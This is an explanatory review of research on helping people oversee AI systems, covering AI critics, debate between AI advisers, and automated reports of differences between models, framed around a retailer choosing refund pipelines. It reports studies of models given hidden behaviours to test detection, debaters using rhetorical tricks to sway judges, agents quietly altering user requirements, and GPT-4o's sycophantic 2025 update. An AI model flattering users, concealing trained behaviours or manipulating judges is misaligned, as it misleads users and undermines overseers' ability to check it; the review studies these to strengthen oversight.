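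### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research for each. They first stated how likely they thought each option was, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to test its answer.

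The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. The quality of the list may have been the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did their research without any AI help also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. With so few people, these results are mainly evidence of how much individuals differ.

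More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave that paid $15 for each correct answer. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. The participants in the GPT-4 experiment had also recorded their own view first, but many probably had little idea of the answer because the subjects were so unfamiliar.

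Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. Similarly, a report might recommend the early closer to the refunds manager because that pipeline quotes the policy correctly, records every payment and replies within a minute. The manager could confirm all three points and become more confident in the recommendation without learning how the pipeline handles hard tickets.

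Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress in *Confirmation Bias*, the later conference version of the study, that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested, not to aided oversight in general. The fact-checking study suggests why a different method might do better. Everyone in the second experiment saw the AI's verdict before starting their research, and few knew enough to do better than the AI without help. The form of help that worked best for Jain and colleagues left out the verdict, and they tested it on sentences where people already did better than the AI.

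### Better criticisms since 2024

Models have improved so much that older experiments may understate what an AI critic can do now. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence.

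| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important. GPT-5.2 was the only AI reviewer with a significantly higher share of criticisms that passed all three tests than the best humans. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them by forcing them to choose the most important. Scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its importance only 60% of the time, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no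 human reviewer had made, although different AI reviewers often made the same points.

This is a large improvement on the 2022 summaries, and models released since then are even stronger. But Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the criticisms, not whether they led anyone to a better decision. In Wang and colleagues' trial on a single paper, the senior reviewer considered the new critique and ratings and still recommended rejection, as the conference had. So new criticism can change people's ratings without changing the final choice.

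### From single answers to whole pipelines

A search found no experiments that gave AI critics to people choosing among pipelines, though some may exist under another name. The evidence therefore comes from studies of people judging sentences, summaries, code and papers.

The findings about deference are the most likely to apply to choosing a pipeline. The refunds manager knows less about how a pipeline works than a freelancer could learn about a legal question in 20 minutes, so they have at least as much reason to accept a confident verdict. The findings about single flaws also apply when one ticket is enough to show the problem. A critic that can find a planted bug in a short program can probably find some tickets that a pipeline closed early, and the manager can open them.

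The choice of pipeline also depends on how common each flaw is. Suppose one pipeline mishandles 40 of the 400 test tickets and another mishandles eight. If a critic reports five true examples for each, the two lists may look equally bad, and the manager can't tell from them that the first pipeline fails five times as often.

The critic could also report totals, but these would be harder for the manager to check. Even if all 40 tickets it names are bad, it may have missed others among the remaining 360. If the manager read 20 of those and found no problems, a 95% confidence interval would still allow for about 50 more mishandled tickets.

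Pipelines are also much larger than the material in most of these experiments. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not test multi-file programs or bugs spread across many lines. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers lost track of details in long papers and their supplements. Newer models may do this less, but the logs from a single pipeline test can be far longer than a paper.

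A direct trial would need sets of pipelines with a known best choice, and would have to compare people aided by the critic with a rule that always picks the pipeline the critic rates highest. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% good choices, it would need about 356 independent choices in each group. If each choice took an afternoon, comparing two groups would take more than 700 afternoons. By comparison, a worker in the fact-checking study could judge about 14 sentences in an hour.

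## Does debate lead judges to the better answer?

With a critic's report, the refunds manager must work out alone whether each complaint is fair. A debate adds an opponent who has a reason to answer the complaints. To test whether this helps, researchers take questions with known answers, have one debater defend the right answer and another a wrong one, and count how often the judge picks the right one. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Most of these experiments also include consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer.

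### Stories the judge could not read

The early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges only 90 seconds with a story. Judges were more accurate when they also saw selected passages, but adding an argument for each answer brought no further gain. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals and set a five-minute limit. Judges were right about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be noise. Debate did better once judges could not open the story and debaters could show them verified quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*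 (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84% of the time with debates between skilled people and 74% with consultancy, but debates between copies of GPT-4 had no advantage over consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters, and people were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

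The manager's position is between these two kinds of test, because they can open any ticket but have time for very few. In the later tests, the judge's only information about the story came from the debaters. Part of the 28-point gain over no help therefore came from seeing quotations, which a good search tool might supply without any advocates. The ten-point gain over consultancy is better evidence that having an opponent helps, since a consultant could quote the story too.

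### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments such as supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

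The study included 507 people in five experiments. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then picked again.

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Random changes of mind would probably not have produced this large a gain. Since 54 of the judges started out wrong, 23 random switches would have included only about 13 or 14 corrections.

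Consultancy did not make judges more accurate. Of its 80 judges, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than the debate judges reported (58 to 68).

After a debate, 39 of the 92 judges were wrong. Accuracy among those who started with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44.4%, which is still worse than a coin toss. The whole group's final accuracy is not clearly better than a coin toss, because with 92 judges the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%. Debate's final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected more judges than it misled is stronger than the evidence that it made judges reliable.

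Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over because this is close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the two groups are small enough that the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction. Even if a debate teaches the manager how pipeline A handles disputed deliveries, they may still be unable to judge how it handles split payments.

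The judges had been told not to look anything up, so they had to choose between two confident accounts without checking either. The manager can open the tickets that the advocates cite. Debate could therefore be considerably more useful to a manager who takes the time to check them than it was to these judges.

### What the second adviser adds

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied questions on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges could question the AI advisers between rounds. The advisers were all versions of GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite.

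Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, it was 4.7 points higher, which could be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in each group. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics slightly more accurate.

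Consultancy did the most damage when the adviser argued for a false answer and the judge had started with the right one. Only 49% of these judges kept their answer. In a debate, someone always defends the right answer, and mainstream judges abandoned a correct view in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

However, consultancy is an easy opponent to beat, because few retailers would keep an adviser that was wrong half the time. The results from Rahman and colleagues can be used to estimate how good a single adviser would have to be to match debate. Judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for the truth, and in about 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability a, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is

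0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

This reaches debate's 70.1% when a is about 0.70, so a single adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would have served these people better than the debate did. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when the adviser has a reason to mislead. Both are true of a vendor recommending its own pipeline.

### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

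The experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 points, may seem to contradict these results. Each participant judged one debate about a detective story they had not read, in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to exploit a known bias, by anchoring the judge on an early claim, adding length or jargon, or using logical fallacies. They varied whether they rewrote the truthful side or the other side, so they could separate the effect of the tricks from the effect of the truth.

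The 95% interval for the overall shift ran from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study does not show which techniques work. Liu and colleagues had screened the debates on six AI judges, keeping a manipulated version only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The result therefore applies to debates chosen for their power to sway AI judges, and ordinary long-winded arguments may have less effect on people.

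The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks but had no group that judged without a debate, so their results don't show whether debate helped.

Suppose a debate without tricks leaves judges right 57.6% of the time, as in the first study, and tricks shift verdicts by 8.6 points, as in the second. Judges would then be right 66.2% of the time if only the truthful side used tricks, and 49.0% if only the other side did. Both figures are above the 41.3% from before the debate, so debate can improve people's judgment even when the dishonest side's tricks reduce their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. These numbers come from different tasks and are not a forecast for refund pipelines. But the advocate for a worse pipeline has less good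 evidence to offer, and so has more reason to rely on presentation.

Judges in the detective study were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The stories themselves may explain part of this gap, because there were only four and each had a fixed speaking order. As an easy precaution, the retailer could still have both advocates submit their opening statements at the same time and show them to different judges in different orders.

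Paying attention to evidence may also help. Participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Better judges may be more likely to notice such evidence, so this doesn't prove that directing people to it would make them more accurate. The manager could similarly ask which tickets support each advocate's case before deciding which advocate sounds more convincing.

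### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a jury does better than a single judge. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's answers afterwards. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments. After the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than simple majority voting (47 versus 45).

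Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Voting makes a group more accurate only if its members are right more often than not. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. The actual groups followed this pattern. After the debate, the confidence-weighted vote was right in 86% of groups in which most members had started with the true general belief, and in 44% of those in which most had started with the false one.

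In another experiment, group discussion did not make judges more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before talking and 62.2% afterward, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A retailer that uses several judges should probably collect their votes privately before they meet, and choose people with different experience, such as a refunds manager, an employee who answers tickets and someone from customer complaints.

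### When debate helps an AI judge

A retailer with hundreds of debates to settle might want an AI to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found mixed results for models judging the same science debates:

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
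| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by one. The researchers also told models to adopt a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about half. Debate then significantly improved GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

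Discussion among AI judges helped only when the judges differed. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models, each with its own assigned persona, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing a debate. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. In those panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and answer. In the consultancy condition, the strong model defended its own answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model also reviewed the answer and could agree or disagree with it.

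In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. For one of these three pairs, the gain fell to about 7 points under a simpler prompt. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

The critics in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, as Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation predicts. But debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.

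The judge also had to check what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The same two pairs failed to meet both requirements, so the experiment does not show which matters more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example of each outcome. In the successful case, a program was supposed to reject impossible requests for a certain kind of tree diagram, but its test was too weak. The critic supplied a small request that the program would wrongly accept. The judge worked through it, confirmed the error and rejected the program. In the unsuccessful case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero. The judge produced a table of checks that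 included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and dismissed the objection.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate, so at least there, debate's advantage did not come just from using more computing power. For a single decision, one independent critique may be nearly as good as a full debate, and it uses less computing power. Later rounds could still matter when developers use debate to train models, which this experiment did not test.

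In the successful pairs, the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's own but did not clearly exceed it. If the same is true of people, debate will help the manager most on questions where accepting the critic's verdict would work almost as well. The judges in these pairs checked the critic's claims rather than simply deferring, but their checking did little to correct the critic's mistakes.

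### Choosing among 16 pipelines in an hour

A debate compares two options, while the manager has 16. A knockout tournament would take 15 debates. Sessions in the COVID-19 study averaged about 11 minutes, so the tournament would take two hours and 45 minutes, and the best pipeline would have to win four debates in a row. If the manager judges each of its debates with the same accuracy, its chances are as follows:

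| Accuracy in each debate | Chance that the best of 16 wins the tournament |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 6% |
| 57.6% (science debates) | 11% |
| 70.1% (COVID-19 claims) | 24% |
| 88% (hidden stories with verified quotations) | 60% |

The real odds could be better, since the best pipeline might face obviously bad ones in early rounds, and several finalists might be good enough. But when a choice depends on several judgments in a row, it can often be wrong even if each judgment is fairly accurate.

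With only an hour, the manager would probably do better to get one critique of each pipeline. The critic would name its most serious objection and a ticket that shows it, and the manager would spend two and a half minutes checking each one. That takes 40 minutes and leaves 20 for a debate between the two strongest candidates. The debate could focus on how often each one's fault occurs, because a single ticket cannot settle that. This plan relies on results from AI judges working on code and puzzles, so the retailer should first try it on pipelines with known faults.

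The lack of an agreed right answer is a harder problem. The experiments all scored judges against a known answer, such as the real culprit or the true statement. Some disagreements about pipelines are also factual. For example, the records can show whether pipeline A closed a ticket without paying a valid refund, and a critic that has read all the records may well know better than the manager.

Other disagreements are about what the retailer should value. One pipeline might answer customers within a minute but wrongly refuse two refunds in 100, while another takes a day and wrongly refuses one. A critic can report those numbers, but it is not more accurate than the manager about how much a day's delay matters. Elasky and colleagues' condition therefore does not apply, yet an advocate can still win by changing how much the manager cares about speed. The manager could guard against this by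 writing down acceptable trade-offs before reading any arguments, and by using debates only for questions that can be answered from tickets or code.

For those factual questions, Elasky and colleagues recommend a test before relying on debate. The retailer could ask experienced staff to agree on how each ticket in a sample should be handled, then compare how often the critic and the unaided manager spot the ones a pipeline mishandled. If the critic does no better than the manager, a debate will probably add little, and the manager should spend the hour reading tickets instead. If the critic does better, the retailer should also watch a few practice debates to see whether the manager opens the tickets that the advocates cite.

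## Do difference reports show the differences that matter?

A manager comparing two refund pipelines may want a difference report before seeing a critic's list of faults or an advocate's argument. The report helps only if it includes the differences that would change the manager's choice, such as pipeline A's tendency to close hard tickets early.

### Trust and choice in older tools

People had a similar problem before anyone built pipelines around language models. AutoML (automated machine learning) systems clean a table of data, pick a prediction method and tune its settings, and they can produce many pipelines for one problem. For *PipelineProfiler*, Ono, Castelo and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists who worked with such systems, and all six complained about having to read the pipelines one at a time as text files. The resulting tool shows each pipeline as a row in a grid,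 with a column for each component and a score at the end. It also shows which components tend to go with high scores and highlights where the structures of several pipelines differ.

A grid like this describes how pipelines are built. The refunds manager could learn from it that only A makes a second model call, but not how either pipeline handles a disputed delivery.

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, studied whether extra information makes people trust automatically built pipelines. They showed 20 students screenshots about four such pipelines for approving loans. With the basic screenshots, 17 students would not deploy any of the four. When the screenshots also included either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the tool that built the pipelines creates new variables, 16 would deploy one. Average trust in the tool rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5.

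Neither addition showed which pipeline made better loan decisions, and Drozdal and colleagues did not measure whether the students picked the best one. If all four pipelines had been unsound, the same rise in trust would have been a bad result. The students also ranked 27 kinds of information by their importance for trust, placing performance scores first and comparisons of differences between pipelines 18th. So the information that leads people to trust a pipeline may not be what they need to choose between two.

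### The first reports in words

Two tools from 2024 were among the first to summarize differences between language models in words. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) built one of them, *LLM Comparator*, for Google staff who already used an AI rater to pick the better of two responses and explain why. Another model sorts the explanations into themes, such as "is more concise", and the tool counts how often each theme favoured each of the compared models. Kahng and colleagues watched six employees use it. One read many of the responses because the rater is not always right. Another hid the rater's scores and tried to predict them, which is a simple way to avoid accepting the rater's verdict unchecked.

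In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) had a model propose traits on which two systems differ, such as formal versus friendly. They kept the traits that AI judges could agree on and that separated the two systems. In a comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4, these traits identified which model wrote a response 80% of the time but predicted which response users preferred only 61% of the time. Many differences that reliably distinguish two systems therefore matter little to the people using them.

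### How a current report is made

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the programs that show what changed between two versions of a file. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use a method with five steps:

1. Run both systems on the same prompts. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 requests that real people had sent to chatbots.
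2. For each prompt, have a language model read both responses and list the differences, noting which system shows each one more strongly.
3. Replace the systems' names with a placeholder and group differences with similar meanings. Without the names, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same cluster.
4. Have the model summarize each cluster as one statement that someone could test, such as "provides short and concise answers".
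5. Restore the names and assign the statement to the system that most of the cluster's differences pointed to. If that system accounts for less than 65% of them, drop the cluster.

For refund pipelines, the prompts would be tickets, and the responses would include messages to customers and actions such as paying a refund or closing a ticket.

An AI judge then tests each statement on 500 new prompts, without knowing which system the statement is supposed to describe. This gives two scores:

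frequency = prompts on which the behaviour appears ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts on which the predicted system shows it more ÷ prompts on which it appears

In one test, Kempf and colleagues compared a small model with a version trained on risky financial advice. The report correctly stated that the trained version gave harmful advice. The judge saw this on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but the statement was right about which model did so every time. The report also noted that the trained version wrote much shorter responses, which averaged 68 tokens instead of 496.

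Another test compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used more tables, a change nobody had documented. The judge put the frequency at 11.4%, and a direct count showed tables rising from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%. The judge's estimates can therefore be roughly right, at least for something as easy to see as a table. But the statements about these two versions were only 63% accurate on average, when guessing would give 50%.

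### Testing differences before reporting them

A method that proposes dozens of differences will propose some that look real only by chance, just as a search over many pipelines will find some that score well by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by using one set of prompts to propose differences and another to test them.

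The method first sorts the prompts by topic. For each topic, a model reads about 20 responses from each system and proposes a difference between the systems. A second model then reads the proposed difference and a single new response, without being told which system wrote the response, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the first system. If the difference is real, the first system's responses should tend to score higher. A statistical test checks whether they do, and a correction for testing many differences at once limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5%.

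To test whether the method finds real differences, Pope and colleagues secretly told one copy of a model to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as being a Hindu or wanting power. They tried 36 traits, four times each, and counted only findings from prompts about other traits. Even so, in all 144 runs, at least one finding named the planted trait. On average, prompts about 65% of the other traits led to a finding that named the planted one.

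They then compared three models with versions that developers had altered. The table gives the average number of proposed differences that passed the test.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 proposed) | Completing sentences (50 proposed) | Common misconceptions (15 proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
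| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

With a 5% limit, we should expect at most about five of the 108 findings in the first column to be false, and at most about two of the 41. The zero is also reassuring, because none of the 135 proposed differences passed where the change probably had little effect.

The findings included side effects that few people would have thought to test for. The model with ten edited facts kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, perhaps because one edit involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. A standard set of yes-or-no personality questions had shown almost no change. The model trained to forget Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and gave vaguer answers about other subjects.

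A finding passes this test if it helps a model tell the two systems apart, so parts of it can still be wrong. A statement that A "replies quickly, cites the policy and refuses invalid claims" could pass because of the first two parts, even if the third is false. The number of findings that pass also depends on which model does the scoring. For the edited model, an average of 29 differences per set of prompts passed with one scorer, but 14 and 17 with two others. The 5% limit controls how many false differences reach the manager, but not how many real ones the method misses.

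### Comparing internals and habits

Some researchers look for differences inside the models. A crosscoder is a program that learns a shared dictionary of patterns, called features, in the internal activity of two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of this dictionary for features that only one model uses. In an artificial test with 102 such features, their version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually with more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many.

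A program that compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely it follows the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Nobody had told the program to look for this. Turning the feature up or down changed how much Qwen censored its answers.

This method might reveal tendencies that rarely show in a model's responses, but it suits the retailer poorly. It needs access to a model's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. It also can't explain differences between A and B if they use the same model and differ only in their harnesses, for example if one line in a prompt causes the early closing.

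Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, instead profile each agent separately on 23 habits, such as when it asks the user questions and what it does when the user's requirements conflict. They ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and had an AI judge label the habits. When requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative, while Qwen and Google models more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear. When Song and colleagues matched a model's profile from half of the tasks against profiles from the other half, they identified the right model 90% of the time.

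Profiles are convenient for a long list. The retailer would need 120 reports to compare every pair of its 16 finalists, but only 16 profiles. It should build the profiles from records of real behaviour, because when Song and colleagues asked models to describe their own habits, the models identified their most common behaviour only 51% of the time, against 33% for random guessing.

A fixed list of habits has the same weakness as a fixed set of tests. The 23 habits are general, so the retailer would have to add its own, such as closing tickets without deciding the claim. It would probably think to add that one only if it already suspected the problem.

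### Differences that never reach the report

A report can fail the manager by leaving out an important difference. Suppose A closes 1 ticket in 200 early and B never does. The chance that a sample of 100 tickets contains even one example is

1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰ = 39%.

In the other 61% of cases, the sample would contain no examples of early closing, so no model could report it. A method that looks for recurring differences is more likely to notice early closing if the sample contains two or more examples, but the chance of that is only 9%. Running both pipelines on all 400 past tickets raises the chance of at least one example to 87%.

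The retailer needs more tickets to show that the difference is not luck. If A and B were equally likely to close a ticket early, the probability that five early closings would all come from A would be 1/32, or about 3%. For four closings, it would be 1/16, or about 6%, which is too high to pass a test at the 5% level. So the retailer needs at least five examples, and must run both pipelines on about 1,340 tickets to have an 80% chance of getting them. Correcting for testing many proposed differences would raise this number.

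Choosing hard tickets helps much more than adding random ones. If 1 ticket in 20 is hard and A closes a tenth of the hard ones early, the overall rate is still 1 in 200, but a sample of 100 hard tickets would almost certainly include several that A closes early. The retailer can build this sample from old complaints and cases that employees remember as difficult.

This works only if someone can guess which tickets bring out the behaviour. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that its developers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Their method missed the assumption because only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to show it, and even on those the model showed it less than 7% of the time. A larger set of 513 prompts, chosen for their relevance to gender, still showed no clear difference from the original model. But the assumption appeared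 in answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding.

The model that writes the report can also miss differences that appear in the sample. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with the differences human annotators had listed between human and ChatGPT answers. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts. The researchers suspect a weakness in the model that proposed the differences, which was itself a GPT model.

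Measures such as frequency and accuracy cannot reveal these omissions, because they apply only to differences in the report. The retailer could measure omissions by planting faults, as it would for critics, in copies of a pipeline so that they close tickets early at rates such as 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. A simple program that lists differences in the pipelines' actions would also help, because it would catch even a single ticket that one pipeline refunded and the other closed without a refund.

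### Differences that the report ranks too low

A report can list every difference and still make the important one easy to miss. In the financial-advice test, shorter responses appeared on 83% of prompts and harmful advice on 3.4%, so a report that ranked differences by frequency would put the harmful advice far below the difference in length.

Some earlier work ranked differences by a single score, which Kempf and colleagues show is equivalent to

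frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

Suppose A greets customers more warmly on 80% of tickets and the report gets the direction right 90% of the time. The greeting scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Early closing on 1 ticket in 200, with perfect accuracy, scores 0.005, so the greeting ranks higher, with 128 times the score. But the greeting costs customers nothing, whereas if the retailer handles 10,000 tickets and the average refund is $60, early closing costs 50 customers a total of $3,000.

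Kempf and colleagues also had three AI models rate how interesting each difference would be if true, on a scale from 1 to 5, taking its practical impact into account. The statement that the trained model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice averaged only 2.67, while the statement that it often made up facts averaged 3.33. The raters may have marked the first statement down for being vague, but sorting by these ratings would still wrongly place dangerous advice below made-up facts.

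The manager should set the order of the differences instead. As with trade-offs before a debate, the manager could name a few priority outcomes in advance, such as a customer losing a valid refund, and have the report start with any differences that affect those outcomes, however rare.

### True differences that mislead

A report can also include the right difference and put it near the top, but frame it in a way that leads the manager to the wrong conclusion. For example, a report could describe the same tickets as "A asks for more evidence before approving difficult claims", which makes A sound careful, or as "A asks for documents that customers have already sent, then closes the ticket", which makes A sound broken.

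In the financial-advice test, for example, Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that picks out features in a third model's internal activity as it reads the responses. One of the method's statements called the advice "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful", and added that the model often presented it as "a simplified or overly confident solution". This milder description fitted 17.2% of prompts, five times as many as the blunt one, and the AI raters rated it much more interesting (4.33 compared with 2.67). Another statement began by noting that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", and mentioned harmful actions only at the end, which a busy manager might not reach.

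The choice of cases can also mislead. *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering* (Li and Storhaug, 2026) demonstrates a report on three agents that look for code changes that fix security flaws. An AI model summarized each agent's run, compared the agents on the same case, and then combined the comparisons. The report is close to what the retailer needs because it compares how the agents worked as well as what they answered.

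The report concluded that the Llama agent "consistently outperforms others" because it checked basic facts such as dates and versions first. But Li and Storhaug had picked ten cases that the Qwen agent got wrong, so Qwen was certain to look bad. They also told the summarizing model whether each run had succeeded and asked it to explain why. A model given the result can usually produce a plausible reason for it, whether or not that was the real cause. Li and Storhaug meant only to show that such reports are feasible, and they warn that the summaries could be biased or deceptive.

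The retailer can avoid the first problem by choosing tickets at random, or for a reason that favours neither pipeline. It can avoid the second by hiding the scores from the model that writes the report. The best protection against slanted wording is probably a report that gives evidence without judging which pipeline is better, and a manager who reads a few tickets for each difference before reading the summary.

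### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These failures matter most when a report conflicts with good test results. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good evaluation and trial results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

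Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the models' internals could hypothetically have flagged the problem before release. A report on the two versions' behaviour might also have helped, though this is conjecture. It could have measured what the testers only vaguely felt, such as how often the new version praised a bad plan that the old one had questioned. The testers could then have read those conversations and shown the people making the decision a rate and 20 examples, which are much harder to set aside than a sense that something is off.

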